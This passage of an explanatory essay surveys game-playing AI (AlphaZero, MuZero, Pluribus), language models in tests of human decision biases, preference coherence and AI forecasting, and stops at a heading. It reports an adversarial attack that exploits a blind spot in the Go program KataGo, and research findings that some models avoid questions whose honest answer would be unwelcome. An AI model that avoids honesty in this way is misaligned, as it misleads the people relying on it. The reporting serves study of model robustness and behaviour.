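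The *value network* predicts who will win. The team first trained it on complete human games, and it memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one outcome, so each added little new information. The team solved this by training the network on 30 million positions, each from a different game that AlphaGo played against itself. The two errors were then almost equal.

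AlphaGo used both networks in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores one line of play at a time. At each step in a line, the program follows the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where s is the position, Q is the average result of the lines that have gone through this move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of visits so far. Suppose that one move has a probability of 0.4 and nine visits, and another has 0.1 and none. Their bonuses are in the ratio 0.04 to 0.1, so the search tries the neglected move next unless the first has been doing clearly better. When a line reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, and updates Q for every move along the line. In the end it plays the move with the most visits.

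The version of the policy network that imitated humans worked better in this search than the stronger self-trained one. The researchers guess that this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. No program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board before. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

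### AlphaZero and the search-and-distil loop

AlphaZero did without human games altogether. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, it started with the rules and a randomly initialised network that outputs both move probabilities **p** and a value v. It learned entirely from *self-play*, meaning games against itself:

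1. In each position, the program runs a tree search guided by the current network. The share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, **π**.
2. It picks a move according to **π**, for whichever side is to play, and continues until the game ends.
3. The rules give the result z, which is 1, 0 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that **p** moves towards **π** and v moves towards z.
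5. The next games use the updated network.

Step 4 minimises the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those found by the search. The third keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The program then explores 800 lines and finds that the second move works out best, so it visits the moves 160, 560 and 80 times. The network's new training targets are those shares of the visits, 20%, 70% and 10%. After enough training, the network favours the second move without a search, and the next search can use its 800 lines to look further ahead. "Distil" here means that the network learns to produce in one step what previously took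 a long calculation. The program also generates its own training data by playing against itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion, after four hours of training that used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and beat a version of its predecessor AlphaGo Zero 60–40 at Go. In chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, so much of its advantage came from better judgement, not supplied by people, about which lines to examine.

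### MuZero learns its own model

AlphaZero still needed the rules to look ahead. For most tasks outside games, nobody can write down exactly what each action will lead to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, a program that learns to predict the consequences of its actions. One part of its network turns what the program observes into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A third part outputs move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The search can then run entirely on hidden states.

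MuZero's network is trained only to predict rewards, values and good moves several steps ahead, so its hidden states don't have to resemble a board and can leave out details that don't affect those predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari video games, with scores scaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester 100%, its median was 2,041%. It used 20 billion frames per game, equal to more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version designed to learn from less data reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play.

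Looking ahead helped MuZero less in Atari than in Go. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulated lines per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate than in Go. But MuZero also played well when it took the network's first choice with almost no search, which suggests that training had built most of the benefit of searching into the network.

### A general algorithm and its narrow products

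*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. This is true of the algorithm, but each trained system was narrow. DeepMind used the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, changing only the amount of random exploration to suit the number of legal moves, but it trained a separate copy for each game. The copy that beat Stockfish could not play Go, and its four hours of chess training did not shorten the training of the Go copy.

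A human chess player who takes up Go already knows what a turn is, that it helps to think about the opponent's reply, and that a small sacrifice can be worth making. Applying a general algorithm to one task after another, by contrast, produces many specialist programs, and combining them requires something more.

The method carried over to some work outside games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a project that used MuZero for rate control in video compression, which is deciding how much data to use for each part of a video. Like a game, this task lets a computer try an action many times and score the result automatically. The method has much less to learn from when attempts are slow or expensive, or when people disagree about what counts as winning.

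### Poker and the arithmetic of regret

Schrittwieser and colleagues state in a footnote that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. The best move in chess depends only on the position, but the value of a bet in poker depends on what the opponent thinks it means, which depends on how the player would have bet with other cards. A player who raises only with good hands reveals them by raising, so good play has to be partly random.

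Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example, and *regret minimisation* is a way to learn it. After each round, you work out how much better each alternative would have done and add this to a running total for that move. Suppose a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and you play rock against paper in the first round. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. You then choose your next move with probabilities proportional to these regrets, which are one third for paper, two thirds for scissors and zero for rock.

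Now suppose you play scissors and the opponent plays rock. You lose again, which adds 1 to rock's regret and 2 to paper's. The totals are now 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the new mix is one sixth rock, one half paper and one third scissors. The mix keeps shifting, but if both players follow this rule, their *average* mixes approach one third for each move. That is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The average mixes also approach an equilibrium in any other two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

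*Counterfactual regret minimisation* extends the idea to poker by keeping separate regret totals for every situation a player could face (the player's own cards plus the betting so far). Regrets count for more in situations that the deal and the other players' choices are more likely to produce. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm used a version of this for Pluribus, their 2019 program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus played against copies of itself to build a rough strategy for the whole game, treating similar hands and similar bets as the same. During a real hand, it refined that strategy by searching a few moves ahead, allowing for opponents changing their style of play later in the hand.

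With six players, the guarantee about equilibrium no longer holds, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results. In 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, it won about 4.8 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. This is good evidence that it was better than they were, but not overwhelming, because luck in poker takes many hands to even out.

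Equilibrium play also doesn't always win as much as possible. Against someone who always plays rock, an equal random mix of rock, paper and scissors breaks even on average, while paper wins every time. A player who maximises expected utility and has good evidence about an opponent's habits should exploit those habits, although doing so can make the player predictable too.

### A superhuman program with a blind spot

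KataGo is a Go program that learned by an AlphaZero-style loop and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker trained against it. The attacker won more than 97% of games, although it did not play Go well in the ordinary sense. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring while KataGo failed to respond. A stronger version of the attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

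KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker then won 65% of games against the version from December 2023. After the developer added positions from that attack too, another new attacker won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, which was searching 65,536 positions per move. The rings had different shapes, but a human could easily handle all of them. The added training made attacks harder to find and less successful, but it did not teach KataGo a general rule about rings.

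This probably happens because self-play trains a program on the positions that its own copies tend to reach, and strong players rarely build such rings. More search doesn't help much if the network misjudges all the positions where the search ends. A high rating measures performance against normal opponents, so it is weak evidence of how the program performs in the worst case.

The attackers had a huge number of practice games against KataGo, which could not adapt. Nobody has ever been able to prepare for a human champion in that way, and people might have similar weaknesses. This is a fair reason not to conclude that humans are more reliable players in general. The attack is still a concern for anyone who deploys a program, because a program stays the same between updates and anyone with a copy can search it for weaknesses. Once someone had found this weakness, a person could exploit it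 by hand.

### Language models at the same games

Unlike AlphaZero, a single trained language model can play almost any game that someone describes in words, but usually not as well as a specialized program. Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle run a public competition for language models called Game Arena. OpenAI's o3 won the first chess exhibition in August 2025, according to the chess news site Chessdom. The models received the game as text and had no tools or list of legal moves.

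*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading models of February 2026 more thoroughly. In chess, weaker models such as DeepSeek V3.2 often needed more than ten retries per game because they proposed illegal or garbled moves, especially late in the game, when memorised openings no longer helped. Gemini 3 Pro Preview needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game and had the highest chess rating, but at poker it folded too readily and lost 15 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.2 ranked only fourth at chess but won 47 big blinds per 100 hands at poker. That is nearly ten times Pluribus's rate, but Pluribus played professionals, while GPT-5.2 played other language models, including one that lost 95 big blinds per 100 hands.

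*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) compares models with human players by placing the models on the Elo scale of the website Lichess, based on their games against chess programs of known strength. On an Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, which is 76% for a gap of 200.

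| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Leela, a specialised chess network | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen, a language model joined to Leela | 2697 |
| Median International Master | 2560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |

By this measure, a typical grandmaster should score about 95% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model played only 32 games, so the ratings are rough, and newer models have come out since. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives Leela's figure.

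The Princeton team trained its own system, Queen, by running the search-and-distil loop in words. Queen explains a chess position and names three promising moves, then explains the position after each one. A second language model merges these into a fuller explanation of the original position, and Queen trains on the result. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697. Unlike AlphaZero, Queen had help from an outside program, Stockfish, which filtered out bad moves at several stages.

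Most of Queen's chess ability also depends on Leela. Novaknown reports a rating of only 514 for the language model "left behind" without the engine. This slightly misdescribes the experiment, in which the team trained a separate version without Leela and compared it with an early Queen rated 1782. The separate version lost every game, so the language model had learned very little chess of its own.

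*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest recent comparison of AI models at games. By November 2026, Game Arena had run 147,015 matches between 39 models in ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a word-association game for teams. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a combined rating of 424, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 361, Claude Fable 5.2 at 356 and GPT-6 Astra at 313. GPT-6 Luna came last with 78. At these ratings, Carbon should take about 88% of the points against Luna, but only 59% against Argon. The ratings are relative to the other models, so they cannot be compared with the Lichess figures or a human's rating.

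Gemini 4 Carbon was also at or near the top in all six skills the team profiled, from planning to social reasoning. This looks more even than the February results, in which the best chess model lost money at poker. However, the poker data cover only 28 of the 39 models, and most of these games are old and widely written about. Interactive puzzle games with unstated rules are a better test of how a model copes with something new.

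Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did not let the models use tools. Even a weak language model could play superhuman chess if its scaffold let it run Stockfish and pass on the engine's moves. The model would still have to recognize a chess position and know which program to use, and for many practical tasks no such program exists.

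## Language models in tests of human bias

A program that wins at games succeeds in one environment, but it may still make inconsistent choices elsewhere or hold beliefs that don't match the evidence. Psychologists test people for these failures with short written problems, and researchers can give most of the problems to a language model word for word.

### One choice described in two ways

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine that they had received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned. They could then take another 500 for certain or a 50% chance of another 1,000. Most people took the certain 500. In a second problem, people imagined that they had received 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Most people chose the gamble.

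The two problems offer exactly the same outcomes. In both, the sure option leaves people 1,500 richer than they were at the start, and the gamble leaves them either 1,000 or 2,000 richer with equal probability. If w is a person's original wealth and u is the utility of money, preferring the sure 500 in the first problem means that

$$u(w + 1500) > \tfrac{1}{2}\,u(w + 1000) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u(w + 2000)$$

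Preferring the gamble in the second problem means the left side is *smaller* than the right. No utility function can satisfy both conditions, however cautious or adventurous the person is. Someone who plays safe both times or gambles both times is consistent.

Kahneman and Tversky explained the usual answers with *prospect theory*. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, here the money they have just received, and each further gain or loss matters less to them. A gain of 1,000 feels less than twice as good as a gain of 500, so they prefer a sure 500 to a 50% chance of 1,000. A loss of 1,000 also feels less than twice as bad as a loss of 500, so they prefer a 50% chance of losing 1,000 to a sure loss of 500.

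Early results suggested that language models might be more consistent than this. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo spent a budget consistently as prices changed. For example, if apples cost €1 and loaves €2, a shopper with €10 might buy two apples and four loaves. Four apples and two loaves would have cost only €8, so the shopper apparently prefers the first basket. If the prices then swap and the shopper buys four apples and two loaves, the choices are inconsistent, because the first basket now costs only €8. GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices were more consistent than people's in several kinds of decision, and also more uniform. However, Reusens, Goethals and Martens note in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) that this result was highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

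### Human-like preferences and rational beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues gave sixteen classic problems to twelve models. They tested a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. All twelve are now old and predate reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

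Six of the problems were about preferences, including the lottery pair. The other ten were about beliefs, such as whether a model neglects base rates or expects a coin to "make up for" a run of heads. The team put each problem to each model 100 times and sorted the answers into rational, human-like (the typical human mistake) and other. The large models did as follows:

| Model | Preference problems with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief problems with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
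|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Across all four families, newer and larger models were significantly less rational on preferences and more rational on beliefs. On preferences, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one problem, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On beliefs, the old Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. The increase in human-like preferences with model size was the only change that could easily be due to chance.

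In the lottery pair, Bini and colleagues counted only choosing the sure option both times as rational and put gambling both times under "other", although it is just as consistent. This scoring can't explain their results, because none of the four large models gave any "other" answers to that problem.

The team also tried a more realistic forecasting task. A model saw a chart of 40 past values of a quantity that follows the rule

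$$x_t = \mu + \rho\, x_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

where ε is random noise and ρ sets how much of today's value carries over to tomorrow. People typically overestimate ρ and so expect a high value to stay high for too long. The smaller models made the same mistake. The large ones were close to the true ρ when they forecast the next value, but overestimated it when they forecast five steps ahead. Telling the large models the exact rule made their next-step forecasts worse, whereas people's forecasts stay about the same.

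A one-sentence prompt asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised rational answers by 4.3% on preferences and 3.3% on beliefs. Adding a four-step recipe for calculating expected utility did not help further. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, reduced rational answers on three of the preference problems by about 29%.

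Bini and colleagues conjecture that preferences became more human because developers train models on human ratings, and that beliefs became more accurate because larger models learn more statistics from more data. They tested neither idea. The first is plausible because a rater can easily see that 95% is the wrong answer to a question about a medical test, but may well share the model's preference for a guaranteed 500.

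### Copying choices that reveal nothing

The harm done by the summary suggests that reading about a bias can encourage it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied this in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, using GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, which are also older models. They told the models that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth exactly the same, and that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone who wants more money would choose this way, so the choices don't show whether people like Tenits.

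The models then chose between a sure amount in one of the currencies and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. They took the sure amount more often when it was in Tenits. When the researchers swapped the names in the story, the models favoured Tanas. The effect was about as strong as in a companion experiment where people had actually given up money to get their favourite currency, for example by taking 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. GPT-4o made the same error in its explanations in every run, treating the larger amounts people had picked as evidence of a favourite currency.

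In the companion experiment, copying was less common when it lowered the expected winnings. The human preference swayed 37.5% of runs when following it did not lower the expected winnings, and 17% when following it halved them.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then tested the models for *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They offered the models coin tosses that won $6 or lost some other amount, and calculated the weight on losses from the point at which a model stopped accepting. A weight of 1 means that losses and gains count equally. GPT-4o's weight was 1.09 when it had nothing to read first. The weight rose to 1.79 when GPT-4o first read the abstract of a review that put the human figure at 1.96, even though the review describes loss aversion as a bias. It was 1.04 when GPT-4o instead read the abstract of a later reanalysis, co-written by Yechiam, that put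 the human figure at only 1.07. Qwen2.5's weight changed in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 to 1.17.

This experiment has a serious weakness, because the prompt told the models to answer "using only the information provided" in the abstract. A model could reasonably take that as a request to choose as the people in the review did. Another of their experiments is more convincing because it left out this instruction. It described an invented study in which people were either loss-averse or keen to gamble, and both models leaned the same way as the people. Changing the number of participants from 43 to 10,583 made almost no difference, although a sensible reader would trust the smaller study less.

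A small change in how the choices are presented can weaken the effect. When GPT-4o had to decide on all the coin tosses together instead of one after another, it made the same choice as people only on the toss where the possible gain and loss were equal, so that choice cost nothing on average.

### Biases larger than the human ones

Some biases are stronger in language models than in people, which we wouldn't expect if the models only imitated people. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested models on a classic problem from business research, in which a shopkeeper must order stock before knowing the demand and can't return what is left over. Each item sells for 12 and costs either 3 or 9, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300.

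It pays to order one more item as long as 12 times its chance of selling is more than its cost. At a cost of 3, that chance must be at least 25%. Demand is above 225 a quarter of the time, so the best order is 225. At a cost of 9, the chance must be at least 75%, and the best order is 75. In general, the best order q* for price p and cost c satisfies

$$P(\text{demand} \le q^{*}) = \frac{p - c}{p}$$

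People usually order too close to the average demand of 150. So did the models, as the average orders show:

| | Cost 3 | Cost 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| People, in an experiment from 2000 | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

When items were expensive, GPT-4 ordered 100 too many, while people ordered 59 too many. When items were cheap, GPT-4 did slightly better than people.

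People and GPT-4 differed more in how they reacted to luck. Demand in one round does not predict demand in the next, so there is no reason to change a good order after a round of unusual demand. After their largest misses, people moved their order towards the latest demand in 17% or 38% of rounds, depending on whether they had started with the expensive or the cheap items. GPT-4 did so in 86% or 93% of rounds.

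Liu and colleagues attribute the errors to the models' architecture, because some remained even when the prompt included the formula for the best order. But their figures suggest a simpler explanation for most of the problem, which is that the models failed to do a calculation they could do when given the formula. With the formula in the prompt and demand between 901 and 1,200, GPT-4o's average order was about one unit from the best, and GPT-4's was off by 13 units at most.

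Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) also reported exaggerated biases in models' moral decisions, and Reusens and colleagues cite evidence that models are more susceptible than people to "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice.

### Models that reason before answering

These results come from models that answered more or less immediately. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared such models with reasoning models by giving 20 models and 360 people the same pairs of gambles. Their reference was an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected payoff.

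Among the best-known models, the reasoning ones (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) behaved much like the imaginary chooser, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5. Swapping the order of the options, or describing gains as losses, changed the conversational models' choices considerably but had little effect on the reasoning models. People were also less sensitive to both changes than the conversational models.

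Comparisons of openly available models suggest that the difference in choices comes from training. A version of Qwen2.5 for general conversation chose like the other conversational models, while a version of the same size trained for mathematics chose almost exactly like the payoff maximiser. Other pairs of models differed in the same way.

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the imaginary maximiser's, but this overstates how irrational they were. The experiment used three basic pairs of gambles, which the researchers picked to show where people depart from the theory. The maximiser is also indifferent to risk, so a cautious person would fail to match it even with perfectly consistent preferences.

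*Framing*, the effect on choices of describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses, is still strong in models that answer without reasoning first. A November 2026 paper by Chandramouli and Gernand, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used another classic problem, about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The loss version says that 400 people will die for certain under the first programme. Across this and three similar stories, all six models chose the certain option less often in the loss version. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

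When the models could read up to four cards with details of the options, such as costs and side effects, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Even GPT-4.1's improvement is hard to interpret, because most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. A model that reads them may choose the safe option under both wordings because the cards gave it a good argument for doing so, not because it recognizes that the two wordings are equivalent.

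Newer models do well on simple bets. According to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 accepted 99.2% of gambles with a higher expected value than the sure alternative and only 2.6% of those with a lower one. The older GPT-4o-mini accepted 53.6% of the worse gambles. When the expected values were equal, GPT-5.2 gambled 27.8% of the time. This preference for safety doesn't reduce average winnings or violate expected utility theory.

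In all these gambles, the model is given the amounts and can calculate. Shopping is different because no formula gives the value of a better jam. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had twelve models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. They set each choice in a context that suggested either pleasure, such as buying a treat after earning a small reward, or practicality, such as a routine purchase. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to pick the premium version in the pleasure context.

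Reasoning did not reliably reduce this effect. The team tested four sizes of Qwen 3 with and without reasoning. Reasoning left the effect about the same in two sizes and increased it in the other two. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both reasoned before answering, were more sensitive to context than the largest Qwen 3 model without reasoning.

How much of this is irrational is debatable. A customer who mentions wanting a treat gives the model a good reason to suggest the nicer jam, and Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be guessing what the user wants. The clearest test of bias is a context that should make no difference. In one pair, the buyer pays either with a gift card or from a bank account, and in both cases keeps whatever they don't spend. The gift card raised premium choices by 36%, compared with 248% for the treat. So the models do seem biased, but much less than the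 headline result suggests.

Reasoning removes most of the bias in problems that can be solved by a definite calculation. It is much less clear whether reasoning also helps when the difficulty is deciding what matters. None of these studies tested GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions across a model's preferences as a whole, whereas a lottery pair can reveal only a single one. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer.

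They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model may answer differently when asked again, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \quad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a certain value. For example, if the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better such a formula predicts choices that the team did not use for fitting, the more coherent the preferences are.

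Larger models' choices fitted a utility function better. They also had fewer circular preferences, the kind that led the academic to pay for a series of swaps that ended with the original contract. If a model chose at random between each pair in a set of three outcomes, two of the eight possible patterns of choice would be circular, so a quarter of triples would be circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Larger models' utility for a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

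This is good evidence that the answers follow some order, but a simple rule could also produce an order. For example, a model that always preferred the outcome with the larger number in it would never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The results for lotteries are harder to explain with such a rule, because the model has to combine values with probabilities.

Coherence did not improve in every respect. One test of how models value the future had them choose between $1,000 now and a different amount later. Larger models increasingly followed a *hyperbolic* pattern, in which value drops steeply over a short delay and more slowly after that. People also tend to discount this way, and it leads to reversals in their preferences. Someone might prefer $1,000 today to $1,100 in a month, but prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. After a year, they would face the first choice again and change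 their mind. Discounting at a constant rate never causes this.

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, which prevents a preference for the first option from distorting the utilities. A more technical criticism is that pooling makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent, when it has really reversed its choice for no good reason. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found large biases of this kind in several of the 20 models tested. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) likewise distinguishes between being coherent about money and ignoring features that have no economic meaning.

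Stated preferences may not affect what a model does, so Wang and colleagues required models to start on the tasks they chose. They also found fewer circular preferences in more capable models, along with some stable tastes. Models tended to choose the shorter version of tedious jobs such as alphabetical sorting, and to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. However, the team notes that Yamin and colleagues (2026), who also studied actual choices, found only moderate coherence.

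*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a test of whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. The writing task stays the same, but success leads to an outcome the model has ranked either high or low. Judges rate the writing without knowing which outcome was at stake. The preferences did not act as incentives. A person who wanted one outcome more would normally put in more effort, so the utilities may better describe how a model answers comparisons than what it pursues.

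A model's preferences can be coherent and still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's answers implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States.

### Reasoning or recall?

Textbooks have reprinted the classic problems for decades, along with the correct answers and the ones people usually give. Language models learn from that kind of text, so they might be giving correct answers from memory, or biased ones if they have mostly seen reports of what people choose. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge they cannot test whether any of their models had seen the scenarios before. The risk is greater for Bini and colleagues, who deliberately kept their sixteen problems close to the originals. Larger models may have answered more belief problems correctly partly because they remember more from textbooks.

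Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The charts in the forecasting task came from newly generated random numbers, so the models could not have memorised the answers, and the large models still predicted the next value better than the small ones. Ge and colleagues changed the classic gambles to make memorised answers less useful. They also replaced the stated odds with lists of past results, for example 15 payoffs of $100 and 5 of $0. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still chose much like the payoff maximiser, while the conversational models' choices moved much further from it.

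Remembering a method is different from remembering an answer. People also learn Bayes' rule from books, and using it doesn't make them less rational. A tester can tell the two apart by changing a famous problem so that the famous answer becomes wrong. If half the city's cabs are Blue instead of 15%, and the witness is right 80% of the time, the probability that the cab was Blue really is 80%, and a model that answers 41% is reciting the answer to the original problem. If the bat in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs £1, rather than £1 more than the ball, the ball does cost ten pence. None of the studies described here measured how much of a model's score comes from recall, and even altered problems resemble the originals. Questions about future events avoid this problem because they have no answers to memorise yet.

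## AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting directly tests whether a system's beliefs fit the facts. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from experts on politics and economics, then waited to see which came true. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later found a small group of people who were much more accurate, whom he named *superforecasters*. AI forecasters are now usually measured against them.

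### Scoring a probability

The standard measure of a probability forecast is the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where p is the forecaster's probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 0.8 to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who gives it 0.6 scores 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the bolder forecaster does worse, with 0.64 against 0.36. Answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time.

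Under this rule, forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe. If an event's true probability is q, the expected score of a forecast p is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when p equals q. The second term comes from chance, and skill can't remove it. For a fair coin, the second term is 0.25, so nobody can expect to do better at predicting tosses than by always forecasting 0.5.

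A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster accurate. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated, but has an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Another says 80% on two days out of seven and 10% on the other five. If those probabilities are right, this forecaster is also calibrated but scores 0.11, because the forecasts help distinguish wet days from dry ones.

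ForecastBench, a public contest for AI forecasters, converts the average Brier score B into an index, 100 × (1 − √B). Perfect forecasts score 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. A forecaster who gave every event a 69% chance would score 69 if all the events happened.

### How an AI forecaster reaches a number

The strongest AI forecasters are language models inside scaffolds. Murphy (2026) describes one in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*. The model starts with a probability of 0.5 and takes up to ten steps. At each step it can search the web, open a page or fetch a series of figures. It also rewrites a short record of its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open.

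One test question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model found that the site uses fixed maps instead of live ones from Google, and it lowered its probability. The name did not appear in time. Separate runs on this question gave very different probabilities, so the scaffold runs every question five times from scratch and averages the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is much larger than the step from 50% to 51%. A final correction makes the probabilities more extreme if the system has been underconfident on other questions, or less extreme if it has been overconfident, though in this case it made little difference.

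Murphy removed the system's parts one at a time to see how much each contributed. Without web search, the system lost 4.6 points on the index. It lost 3.8 points when it had to send all its searches at once and couldn't follow up on what it found, and 3.0 points without the written record of its beliefs.

Simpler designs can also do well. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 only the question and some ordinary tools, then averaged eight forecasts. The start-up Cassi split each question into sub-questions, filtered the search results, collected forecasts from two OpenAI models and had another model review their reasoning. In January 2026 the two systems tied for second place on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters.

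These systems are much cheaper than human experts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, describes asking one firm's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system's estimate was 7%. It took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. But agreement between forecasters isn't evidence that they are right, and nobody can score this question until 2040.

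### ForecastBench and the July 2026 result

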